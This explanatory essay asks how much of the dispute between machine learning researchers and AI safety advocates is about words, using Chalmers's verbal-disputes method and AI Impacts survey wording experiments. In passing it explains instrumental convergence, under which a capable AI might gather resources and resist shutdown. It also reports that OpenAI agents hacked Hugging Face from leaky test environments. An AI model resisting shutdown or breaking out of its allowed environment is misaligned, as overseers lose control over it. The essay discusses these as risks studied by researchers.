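# How much of the disagreement between machine learning researchers and AI safety advocates is about words

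## The disagreement, and the claim that it is about words

Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, produced nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). For more than a decade, researchers in the field have argued with AI safety advocates, who hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that developers and governments should handle it with that risk in mind. They disagree about when AI will match human abilities, how dangerous it will be, how hard it is to make such systems do what people want, and whether enough people are working on that problem. Some observers think much of the disagreement comes from using the same words differently. If so, careful definitions would settle a good part of it; otherwise, they would only show more exactly where people disagree.

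### Two groups that overlap

Machine learning (ML) researchers are people who publish at the field's conferences or build its systems, whatever they think about risk. Safety advocates include researchers and campaigners. Many people belong to both groups, and some of the loudest arguments are between ML researchers. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

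The overlap extends well beyond a few famous people. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause now. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

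Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, sees the field differently. When asked in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) whether young researchers really feared an existential threat, he said that such talk was common among young employees of AI companies, many of whom were not really engineers, but not among researchers. The chief scientists on the list don't fit that description well.

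### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans over a wide range of tasks. This definition doesn't specify how wide the range is, whether it includes physical work such as plumbing, or whether the machine has to be cheaper than the person. "Superintelligence" is a stronger term. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work.

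Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. People use the word both for a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb and for a future system that would run a laboratory without supervision. The definition also doesn't specify whether the user's, the developer's, or everyone's intentions matter.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. It would include a world in which people live comfortably but can never again overrule their machines. "Risk" alone is much broader. The preamble to the superintelligence statement lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, so two people can both call AI "risky" while having almost entirely different scenarios in mind.

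Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to keep a warehouse full would both get further with more computing power, and neither would reach its goal if someone switched it off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even if it had no malice and nobody had given it a wish to survive. Much of the case for existential risk from AI depends on this claim.

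### What the two sides disagree about

Two scientists who have held the top research post at Meta give nearly opposite answers on timing. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. According to Park (2026), in the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He thinks understanding the physical world will require a new kind of system.

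People disagree just as sharply about the size of the risk. LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed the July statement with a comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

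Whether alignment is hard is a separate question, since a person could think AGI is near and also think it will be easy to control. LeCun says developers can fine-tune language models, or train them further, to stop them giving dangerous answers. When OpenAI's software agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. On this account, the remedy is better engineering of a familiar kind. Pessimists expect a very capable system to pursue its goal ruthlessly, whatever its makers hoped. Amodei has called single-minded pursuit of one narrow goal a "hidden assumption" of that view. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, replied in a discussion titled *on the adolescence of technology* that it was "a carefully argued conclusion".

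The last dispute is over whether enough people work on the problem. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worries that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with AI development. It is hard to tell whether other researchers value safety work as much as he does until they agree on what counts as safety work.

### Alexander's argument of 2015

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander made an early and influential case that the two sides were closer than they sounded. The press had been reporting that outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI while the people who built it did not. In response, Alexander listed eminent researchers who had voiced concern, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. He added that the list might suggest a controversy between "believers" and "skeptics", but that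 this was not his impression.

Alexander noticed that the skeptics kept making two points: human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both and thought the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which AI researchers on average expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Bostrom, one of the most prominent believers, had publicly given later dates than that, so the believers were not simply people with shorter forecasts. Alexander concluded that the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing.

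Even there he found little disagreement. The skeptics held that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary aspects of the problem but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers made the same two points in the opposite order. His best evidence came from the skeptics whom journalists liked to quote. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had told an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified investing time and effort.

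Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a short article for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the finding that there was "less controversy than one might expect". Some of Alexander's readers were less impressed. One compared the researchers on the list to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, because people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that left nobody to trust. This is a fair reply to someone who makes both complaints, but it does not remove the selection problem. Alexander also compiled the list by looking for concerned researchers, so it could not show how common concern was.

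Alexander was largely right about the practical question of the day, though. The live proposal in 2015 was that a few capable people should begin work, and LeCun and Horvitz did accept something close to it. The weak point is his inference from shared action to shared belief. LeCun thought an uprising very unlikely. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on Alexander's list, expected a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of his audience and said that such AIs "will not be under our control". These different beliefs led to the same recommendation because it required very little work. A person who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and a person who puts it at one in five can both agree that somebody should look into it.

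### Why it no longer fits

AI companies have since made or proposed larger sacrifices for safety. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, until at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

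People no longer agree on either of the points that Alexander thought everyone shared. The signatories of the July statement wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which conflicts with "nowhere near". Bans are no longer ruled out either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published Krakovna's cheerful summary, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton signed the call, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

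LeCun's position illustrates the change. His estimate of the danger may not have changed much, from "very unlikely" in 2015 to no worry at all in 2026. In 2015 that estimate was compatible with what the safety advocates were asking for, but in Seoul it led him to oppose them on slowing AI down. Jordan is harsher and calls the talk of slowing down "theater".

Alexander had already acknowledged serious differences over urgency, which he traced to whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react in time, a scenario known as a "hard takeoff". In Seoul, LeCun argued against this scenario, saying that AI advances gradually and in many areas at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people.

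### Rival explanations

Alexander's claim was about what people wanted done. The claim that the dispute is mostly verbal goes further. A verbal dispute exists only because the parties mean different things by a word. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in 2030 and means software that can do any office job, while another expects it in 2060 and means machines that can also do all physical work. If they dropped the term and described the machines, each might accept the other's forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed roughly this test for verbal disputes. With four terms as loose as "AGI", "alignment", "risk" and "working on it", some of the quarrel is probably verbal. Loose words can also produce false agreement, where people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Krakovna's summary, that AI researchers agree "research into potential risks is good", could be an example,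 because one reader may think of cars that misread road signs and another of machines that seize power.

Others attribute the disagreement to unfamiliarity. Alexander complained that he saw too little evidence that most AI researchers understood the idea of a hard takeoff. He cited an expert who had dismissed the danger by saying that smart computers "won't create their own goals", when the worry was about what a machine would do to achieve the goals it already had. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least concerned AI experts were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence. The causation could run the other way, since people who find a worry far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

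There is also a good case that the dispute is substantive, meaning that it would remain even if everyone avoided the contested words. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggested that ML researchers differ above all in how far they trust abstract arguments when there is little direct data. Agreeing on definitions would not resolve that difference. Jordan's interview with Cerf also supports this view. Jordan set out what he took to be Hinton's reasoning: we understand how the brain works, we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and the copies can pool what they learn until growth becomes exponential. He then said that none of the steps was credible, so if he described Hinton's reasoning accurately, he understands the argument and thinks it is false.

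Yet Jordan also objects to the vocabulary. In 2019 he was already warning against the term "artificial intelligence", which he expected to cause hysteria, and he regards "AGI" and "superintelligence" as further steps in the same direction. Philosophers call this sort of argument a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a dispute, often with practical stakes, about what a word should mean. In OpenAI's proposal, for example, Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, but they did not say where to set the first limit. Whoever decides how to measure "superintelligence", and how much of it is too much, will also decide which companies have to stop training.

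More than one of these explanations can be true, perhaps of different disputes, but they lead to different expectations. Verbal disputes should shrink once everyone answers the same precisely worded question, and disagreements caused by unfamiliarity should shrink as people learn the arguments. A substantive disagreement should remain after both, and could even grow. People who object to the word itself may refuse to answer a question that contains it, in which case the survey's averages leave out their views.

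## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about the world

In William James's well-known example of a verbal dispute, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "goes round". The man does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being beside the squirrel and then behind it. Once the onlookers see the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about, because they agreed all along about where the man and the squirrel were.

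### What makes a dispute verbal

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. The definition includes "wholly" because people often use a word slightly differently when the difference has nothing to do with their argument. Chalmers's lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, offer a rough check, which is to ask whether the parties would agree about the sentence if they agreed about the word. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but two people can mean the same thing by "killed" and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

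A dispute can be verbal even when the two sides contradict each other. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) repeats an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American remarks that more than seven billion people live on Earth. A German speaker, who thinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as *Billion* does in German, replies that there are far fewer. Both intend the ordinary English meaning, so they contradict each other and the German speaker is wrong, yet they agree about how many people there are. Some talk about AI is probably like this. Many people who say "AGI" have no definition of their own and mean whatever the field means by it, and they can be mistaken about what that is.

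Cohnitz also objects to Chalmers's own definition, because it seems to require speakers to have beliefs, perhaps unspoken, about what their words mean. Research suggests that children learn to use words before they can make judgements about them. Chalmers had considered a similar objection. It doesn't undermine his rough check, which depends only on what would happen if the parties agreed on a meaning, and a survey can test that directly.

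Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. Two researchers might disagree about whether "AGI is ten years away" only because they have different machines in mind. Another two might have the same machine in mind but disagree about how fast robotics will improve. So showing that some people disagree only about words doesn't show that everyone else does.

### The method of elimination

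Asking people to define their terms may not settle whether a dispute is about words. People often can't say what they mean by a word, and the concept they profess (their manifest concept) may differ from the one that guides how they use it (their operative concept). Chalmers's method of elimination avoids this problem by having people state their disagreement without the word.

In the earlier example, one researcher, Ana, expects AGI in 2030, and the other, Ben, expects it in 2060. To apply the method, they first stop using "AGI" and undisputed synonyms such as "human-level AI". They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and check that this disagreement isn't also verbal. If they find one, they ask whether settling it would at least partly settle the original dispute. A disagreement about the price of electricity, for example, counts only if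 it is part of the reason they disagree about AGI. A disagreement about how scientists ought to use words doesn't count, because it bears on the original dispute only through the banned term.

The result could be any of the following:

- **Wholly verbal.** Ana was giving the date for office software and Ben the date for machines that can also do physical work. Each accepts the other's date, so no disagreement is left.
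- **Partly verbal.** Ana expects the software in 2030 and the machines in 2045, while Ben expects them in 2040 and 2060. Their dates for "AGI" were thirty years apart, but they are only ten years apart on the software and fifteen on the machines.
- **Substantive.** Both had the same machine in mind from the start, and they are still thirty years apart.

If they suspect the new sentence is ambiguous too, they can repeat the procedure. For example, "software that can do any office job" doesn't specify whether the software has to do the job once in a demonstration or every day at a price an employer would pay. For arguments about what something really is, Chalmers suggests adding numbers to the word. Ana and Ben could call the office software "AGI-1" and the machines "AGI-2". If they agreed on when each would arrive and what each would do to the economy, but still argued about which was really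 AGI, they could only be arguing about how to use the word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent safety advocate, gave similar advice in 2008, recommending that people "taboo" a troublesome word, as in the party game where players describe a word without saying it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the other says that nobody hears it, and they no longer disagree. Yudkowsky's version is a little stricter, because he wanted people to describe what they expect to observe and the mechanisms behind it, and not to invent a new word for the old idea.

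Chalmers calls his method a heuristic, not a definition of a verbal dispute or a mechanical procedure. Somebody still has to judge whether the disagreement left after banning a word is itself verbal, and whether it was part of the original dispute. The method can also fail because the parties have no other words for what they disagree about. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a certain system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and agree about all the good it would do, but only Ana thinks the company ought to build it. If they ban "ought", they will use "right" or "justified", which express much the same idea. If they ban those too, they will still disagree but will be unable to state their disagreement.

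Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, a substantive dispute about a concept so basic that no simpler terms can express what is at issue. He thinks consciousness and existence may also be bedrock concepts, but that such cases are rare. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". The same seems true of "AGI". "Risk" and "alignment" are harder, because a dispute about how much risk is acceptable, or about whose values a machine should serve, may be about what people ought to do. For those terms, finding no other disagreement is weaker evidence that the dispute was verbal.

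### When the word is worth arguing about

A dispute can be verbal and still matter. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks who taste the same chili. One calls it spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but the argument affects what they do next, because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is "spicy". Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The cooks argue over how to use the word by using it in conflicting ways, perhaps without noticing that they are arguing about it.

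People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what a word should cover. On a sports radio programme, two people argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both knew which races the horse had won, but they disagreed about who deserves that honour. Such disputes can have serious consequences in law. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish, while the US Justice Department once required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Two people who apply these definitions to waterboarding may agree about what interrogators do and how it feels, but whether the law forbids it could depend on which definition applies.

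Money has also depended on the term "AGI". For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the changing terms in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. According to a December 2024 news report, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they appointed an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI announced that the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would instead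 continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead.

A very profitable system could have passed the $100 billion test without being general in any ordinary sense. While the clause was in force, lawyers for the two companies could have agreed about everything a system did and still fought over whether it was AGI. The method of elimination would correctly class their dispute as verbal, but the stakes would have been too high for either side to drop it.

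*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) distinguishes such negotiations from disputes about how people actually use a word, which research on usage could settle. It also lists motives for taking part, such as smoothing joint research, winning a political campaign, showing which group one belongs to, or having fun, as some people do when they argue over whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

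It is easy to mistake other disputes for metalinguistic negotiations. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. People who agree on what "safe" means can still disagree about whether a company should release a model. Showing that a dispute about AI is a metalinguistic negotiation would require evidence that the parties agree on the relevant facts and that something they care about depends on how the word is used.

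### False agreement

False agreement, which Chalmers calls "verbal agreement", can be partial or complete, like a verbal dispute. For example, Yudkowsky guessed that if someone asked a group of futurists whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term "artificial intelligence", they might find that they disagreed a good deal.

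The method of elimination works here too, but people have little reason to use it when everyone seems to agree. They may also be bad at noticing when their concepts differ. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied how much people's concepts vary. Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that the overlap was "really low". The magazine reported that people usually believe most others think as they do, even when almost nobody does. Researchers whose work involves arguing about definitions may be more alert to such differences, but the finding is still a reason to check whether the two sides really agree when they seem to.

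### How much of a disagreement is verbal

"Partly verbal" could mean 5% or 95%. To put a number on it, let G be the gap between two groups' answers to a question, such as the difference between their median forecasts. Measure G once with the terms free, so that everyone uses a word in their own sense, and once with the terms fixed, so that everyone answers about the same described machine or event. Then:

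**verbal share = 1 − G(terms fixed) / G(terms free)**

Suppose a survey asks when AGI will arrive without defining it, and the median answer is 2030 among safety advocates and 2070 among ML researchers, a gap of 40 years. When the survey instead describes a machine in detail and asks when it will arrive, the medians are 2035 and 2060, a gap of 25 years. The description removes 15 of the 40 years, so the verbal share is 15/40, or 37.5%. The other 62.5% is disagreement about when the same machine will arrive.

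The share is negative when fixing the terms widens the gap, which means the original wording produced false agreement. Suppose the two groups answer 2040 and 2045 when asked about "AGI", but 2035 and 2055 when asked about the described machine. The gap grows from 5 years to 20, and the verbal share is 1 − 20/5 = −3, or −300%. A very large negative share may only mean that the original gap was tiny, and the share is undefined if that gap was zero, so it is best to report both gaps alongside the share.

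A change of wording can change everyone's answers a lot even when the disagreement isn't about words. If a stricter definition makes both groups' forecasts twenty years later, the gap between them stays the same, so none of it is due to the wording. Group medians can also hide changes in opposite directions. Giving everyone the same definitions might bring some ML researchers closer to the safety advocates and push others further away, leaving the medians where they were.

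The result also depends on which definition of "AGI" the survey uses. In the partly verbal version of Ana and Ben's dispute, the verbal share is 67% if the question is about office software and 50% if it is about machines that can also do physical work. Neither is the true figure for "AGI", so anyone who quotes a verbal share should say which definition it is for.

When a disagreement is about probabilities, the share of it that counts as verbal depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose ML researchers put the chance of an AI "catastrophe" at 10% and safety advocates put it at 40%. When the question specifies human extinction, they answer 1% and 20%. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 19, so the verbal share, the part that disappears when the question is made specific, is about 37%. The result is different for odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it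 doesn't. The safety advocates' odds go from 6 times the ML researchers' odds to almost 25 times. On a log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of the odds, the gap grows from 1.79 to 3.21, and the verbal share is −79%.

So the same four answers look like a partly verbal dispute on one scale and a false agreement on the other. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how much harm to expect, since the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability. Log-odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to persuade one group of the other's view. A claim about how much of a disagreement over risk is verbal should therefore specify the scale, and preferably include the results on both.

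### What evidence the measure needs

A good study would randomly assign people within each group to answer a question with its terms either defined or left open to interpretation. This would give the four sets of answers required by the formula. Without random assignment, something other than the wording could explain a difference in answers. People who volunteer for a long questionnaire with careful definitions may know more about the subject, and forecasts from different years may differ because AI has improved. If the same people answered both versions, some would adjust their second answer to fit their first.

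Even a careful definition may not get everyone to answer the same question. King and Wand (2007) point out in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* that people use the same answer categories differently, so one person's "very concerned" may be another's "somewhat concerned". One partial remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented case that everyone rates on the same scale. For example, both groups could rate the same few imaginary AI accidents, which would show whether they use "serious" in the same way. King warns in *Anchoring Vignettes* that more concrete wording makes answers more reliable without making them more valid. A question about whether AI will pass a certain exam is clear, but people who agree on the answer may still disagree about the danger they were originally arguing about.

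Most of the available evidence falls short of this design but can still answer part of the question. An experiment on ML researchers alone can show how much wording affects their answers, but not whether better wording would bring them closer to safety advocates. Forecasts from both groups with fixed definitions show how much they disagree about those particular outcomes, but not how looser terms would have changed the gap. Studies of how the two groups use a word can show that its meaning varies, but they also need to show that this variation causes the dispute. A public exchange, such as the one about general intelligence between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives no percentage, but readers can restate each person's claims without the contested word and see whether the two still disagree.

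## Survey experiments: how wording changes forecasts of human-level AI and of catastrophe

The best evidence on how wording affects ML researchers' forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. For the third wave, in October 2023, it contacted roughly 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. Katja Grace led a fourth wave in 2024, but its results, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes as "coming soon", don't seem to be out yet, so the 2023 figures are the newest.

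On many topics, the team wrote several versions of a question and gave each version to a random subset of respondents. A common complaint about the survey is that researchers who worry about AI may have been keener to take part, although the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and the team paid people $50 to respond. That could bias the overall level of concern, but it can't explain a difference between wordings, because random assignment spread the worried researchers roughly evenly across the versions.

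### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), rather than asking when AGI would arrive. HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL exists once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

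On average, respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Those asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) gave it a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Grace had not expected this, according to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the later surveys. Grace meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI can't come before full automation of labor.

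The exact size of the gap depends partly on the statistical method. The team fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, none more than 50 years away, so a date like 2116 is partly extrapolation. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found the gap in the raw answers too. Among people who named a date for a 50% chance, the median was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave the chance of success within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

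Most readers hear about only the HLMI forecast. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, of which seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six reported HLMI alone and one reported both. Their readers would think ML researchers expected human-level AI around mid-century, but a sceptic could quote the same survey's FAOL forecast for a date in the next century.

### What could explain the 69 years

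The gap between the two groups' forecasts is about words if they pictured different events. If they pictured the same event and something else in the questionnaire changed their answers, the gap reflects unstable forecasts instead.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expected a world war could therefore consistently give FAOL a later date, and that difference would not be verbal. But this could explain the whole gap only if researchers thought that a disaster big enough to hold back science was more likely than not within three decades. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method has HLMI at 50% in 2047 and FAOL at only 20% in 2051. If the two terms described the same event, researchers could not, on average, have given much more than a 40% chance of getting to 2051 without a disruption,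 since half of 40% is already 20%. The LessWrong post also casts doubt on this explanation, partly because it requires respondents to have read the instructions very closely.

After testing draft questions on people, Grace and colleagues also suspected that some respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, which the phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest. If so, the difference between the two groups' forecasts would be verbal, because they would be dating different events. But the respondents would also be making a strange forecast, that employers would go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

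The team also suspected that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" did not. That would also be an effect of wording, but the survey contains some evidence against it. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. If they had been thinking of physical work, they should have named jobs such as plumber and roofer. Instead, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Respondents also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI.

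A more promising explanation is that people think of a task as narrow, with a clear end, and of a job as including many unwritten responsibilities. The forecasts for individual tasks and jobs fit this well. Respondents thought AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. They put the job of AI researcher later than any of the 39 tasks. Yet they expected HLMI in 24 years. Taken literally, the averages imply that machines will do every task before they can do the job of an AI researcher. Different people answered the different questions, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but it is hard to explain if respondents understood "every task" as Grace did.

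Finally, the order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The FAOL group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then an especially hard occupation they had named themselves. The HLMI group first considered a few tasks drawn at random from the list of 39. The effect of these examples was verbal if people used them to work out what "all tasks" or "all occupations" was supposed to cover, but not if the examples made them think of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked. The LessWrong post suggests checking whether people who drew harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The data are public, so anyone could do this, but it would only show whether the examples mattered, not why.

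In a revised version of the study, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left out the suspicions about adoption and physical work. They kept the broader possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team had assumed, and they still say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap. The narrow reading of "task" seems the most likely main cause, and if it is, much of the gap comes from wording. Nobody has confirmed this by asking respondents what they had in mind.

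Surveys define "HLMI" differently. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two of the same conferences, uses it for machines that can collectively do "almost all economically relevant tasks". Machines could meet that definition and still fail at many of the things that "every task" includes.

### A date for a probability, or a probability for a date

The second experiment kept the same definition and changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

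Both kinds of question ask about the same beliefs. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years should answer "30 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 30 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, calls the two forms "logically equivalent" except that they sample different points on the same curve, but it reports that respondents did not treat them that way on any of the forecasting questions.

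In 2023, respondents asked for dates put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the shift in the overall HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The two groups' raw medians show a similar gap, at 20 and 40 years.

The wording had the same effect on more ordinary predictions. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Among respondents asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave a year before 2043.

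Both halves of the sample read the same definition of HLMI, so the gap between 17 and 34 isn't a disagreement about what the term means. The fixed dates may have suggested a sensible range, or people may find it easier to imagine a date than to hold back a probability, but the surveys don't establish the cause. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might describe expert opinion here as "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. That seems right for much of the spread, because many respondents probably had no forecast until they were asked for one, and then based it on whatever the question provided.

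Differences between questions explain only part of the spread. Among people who answered the same HLMI question in the same form, the middle 70% gave dates from 7 to 50 years away for a 50% chance of HLMI. For FAOL, Adamczewski found two big clusters in the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, one with probabilities near zero and one near 100%. The clusters could arise because respondents understood "full automation" in two different ways, or because two camps understood it the same way but disagreed about when it would happen.

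The researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% chose "not much" and 10% chose "a lot".

### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause and the time frame.

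| Cause and period | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, at any time | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The figure in the second row should be no higher than the figure in the first. The first question covers every case in which humanity dies out because it lost control of advanced AI, and also others, such as extinction in a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. If both groups read their questions literally and reasoned consistently, the second group's average could have exceeded the first's only by chance. Given how widely the answers varied, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had far fewer respondents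 but showed the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

Some respondents may not have read the second question literally. They may have taken "What probability do you put on human inability to control" AI "causing" extinction to ask how likely AI is to kill us if we can't control it. That probability can be higher than the answer to the first question. If enough respondents read it that way, the discrepancy is verbal and a clearer question would remove it. Or they may have understood the question, and the mention of a specific cause made extinction easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It's a mistake about probability, so better definitions wouldn't fix it.

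The 100-year version is also a special case of the first question, and its mean answer was lower, as it should be. The two means imply that researchers place almost 90% of the total risk within the next century, which is a coherent view.

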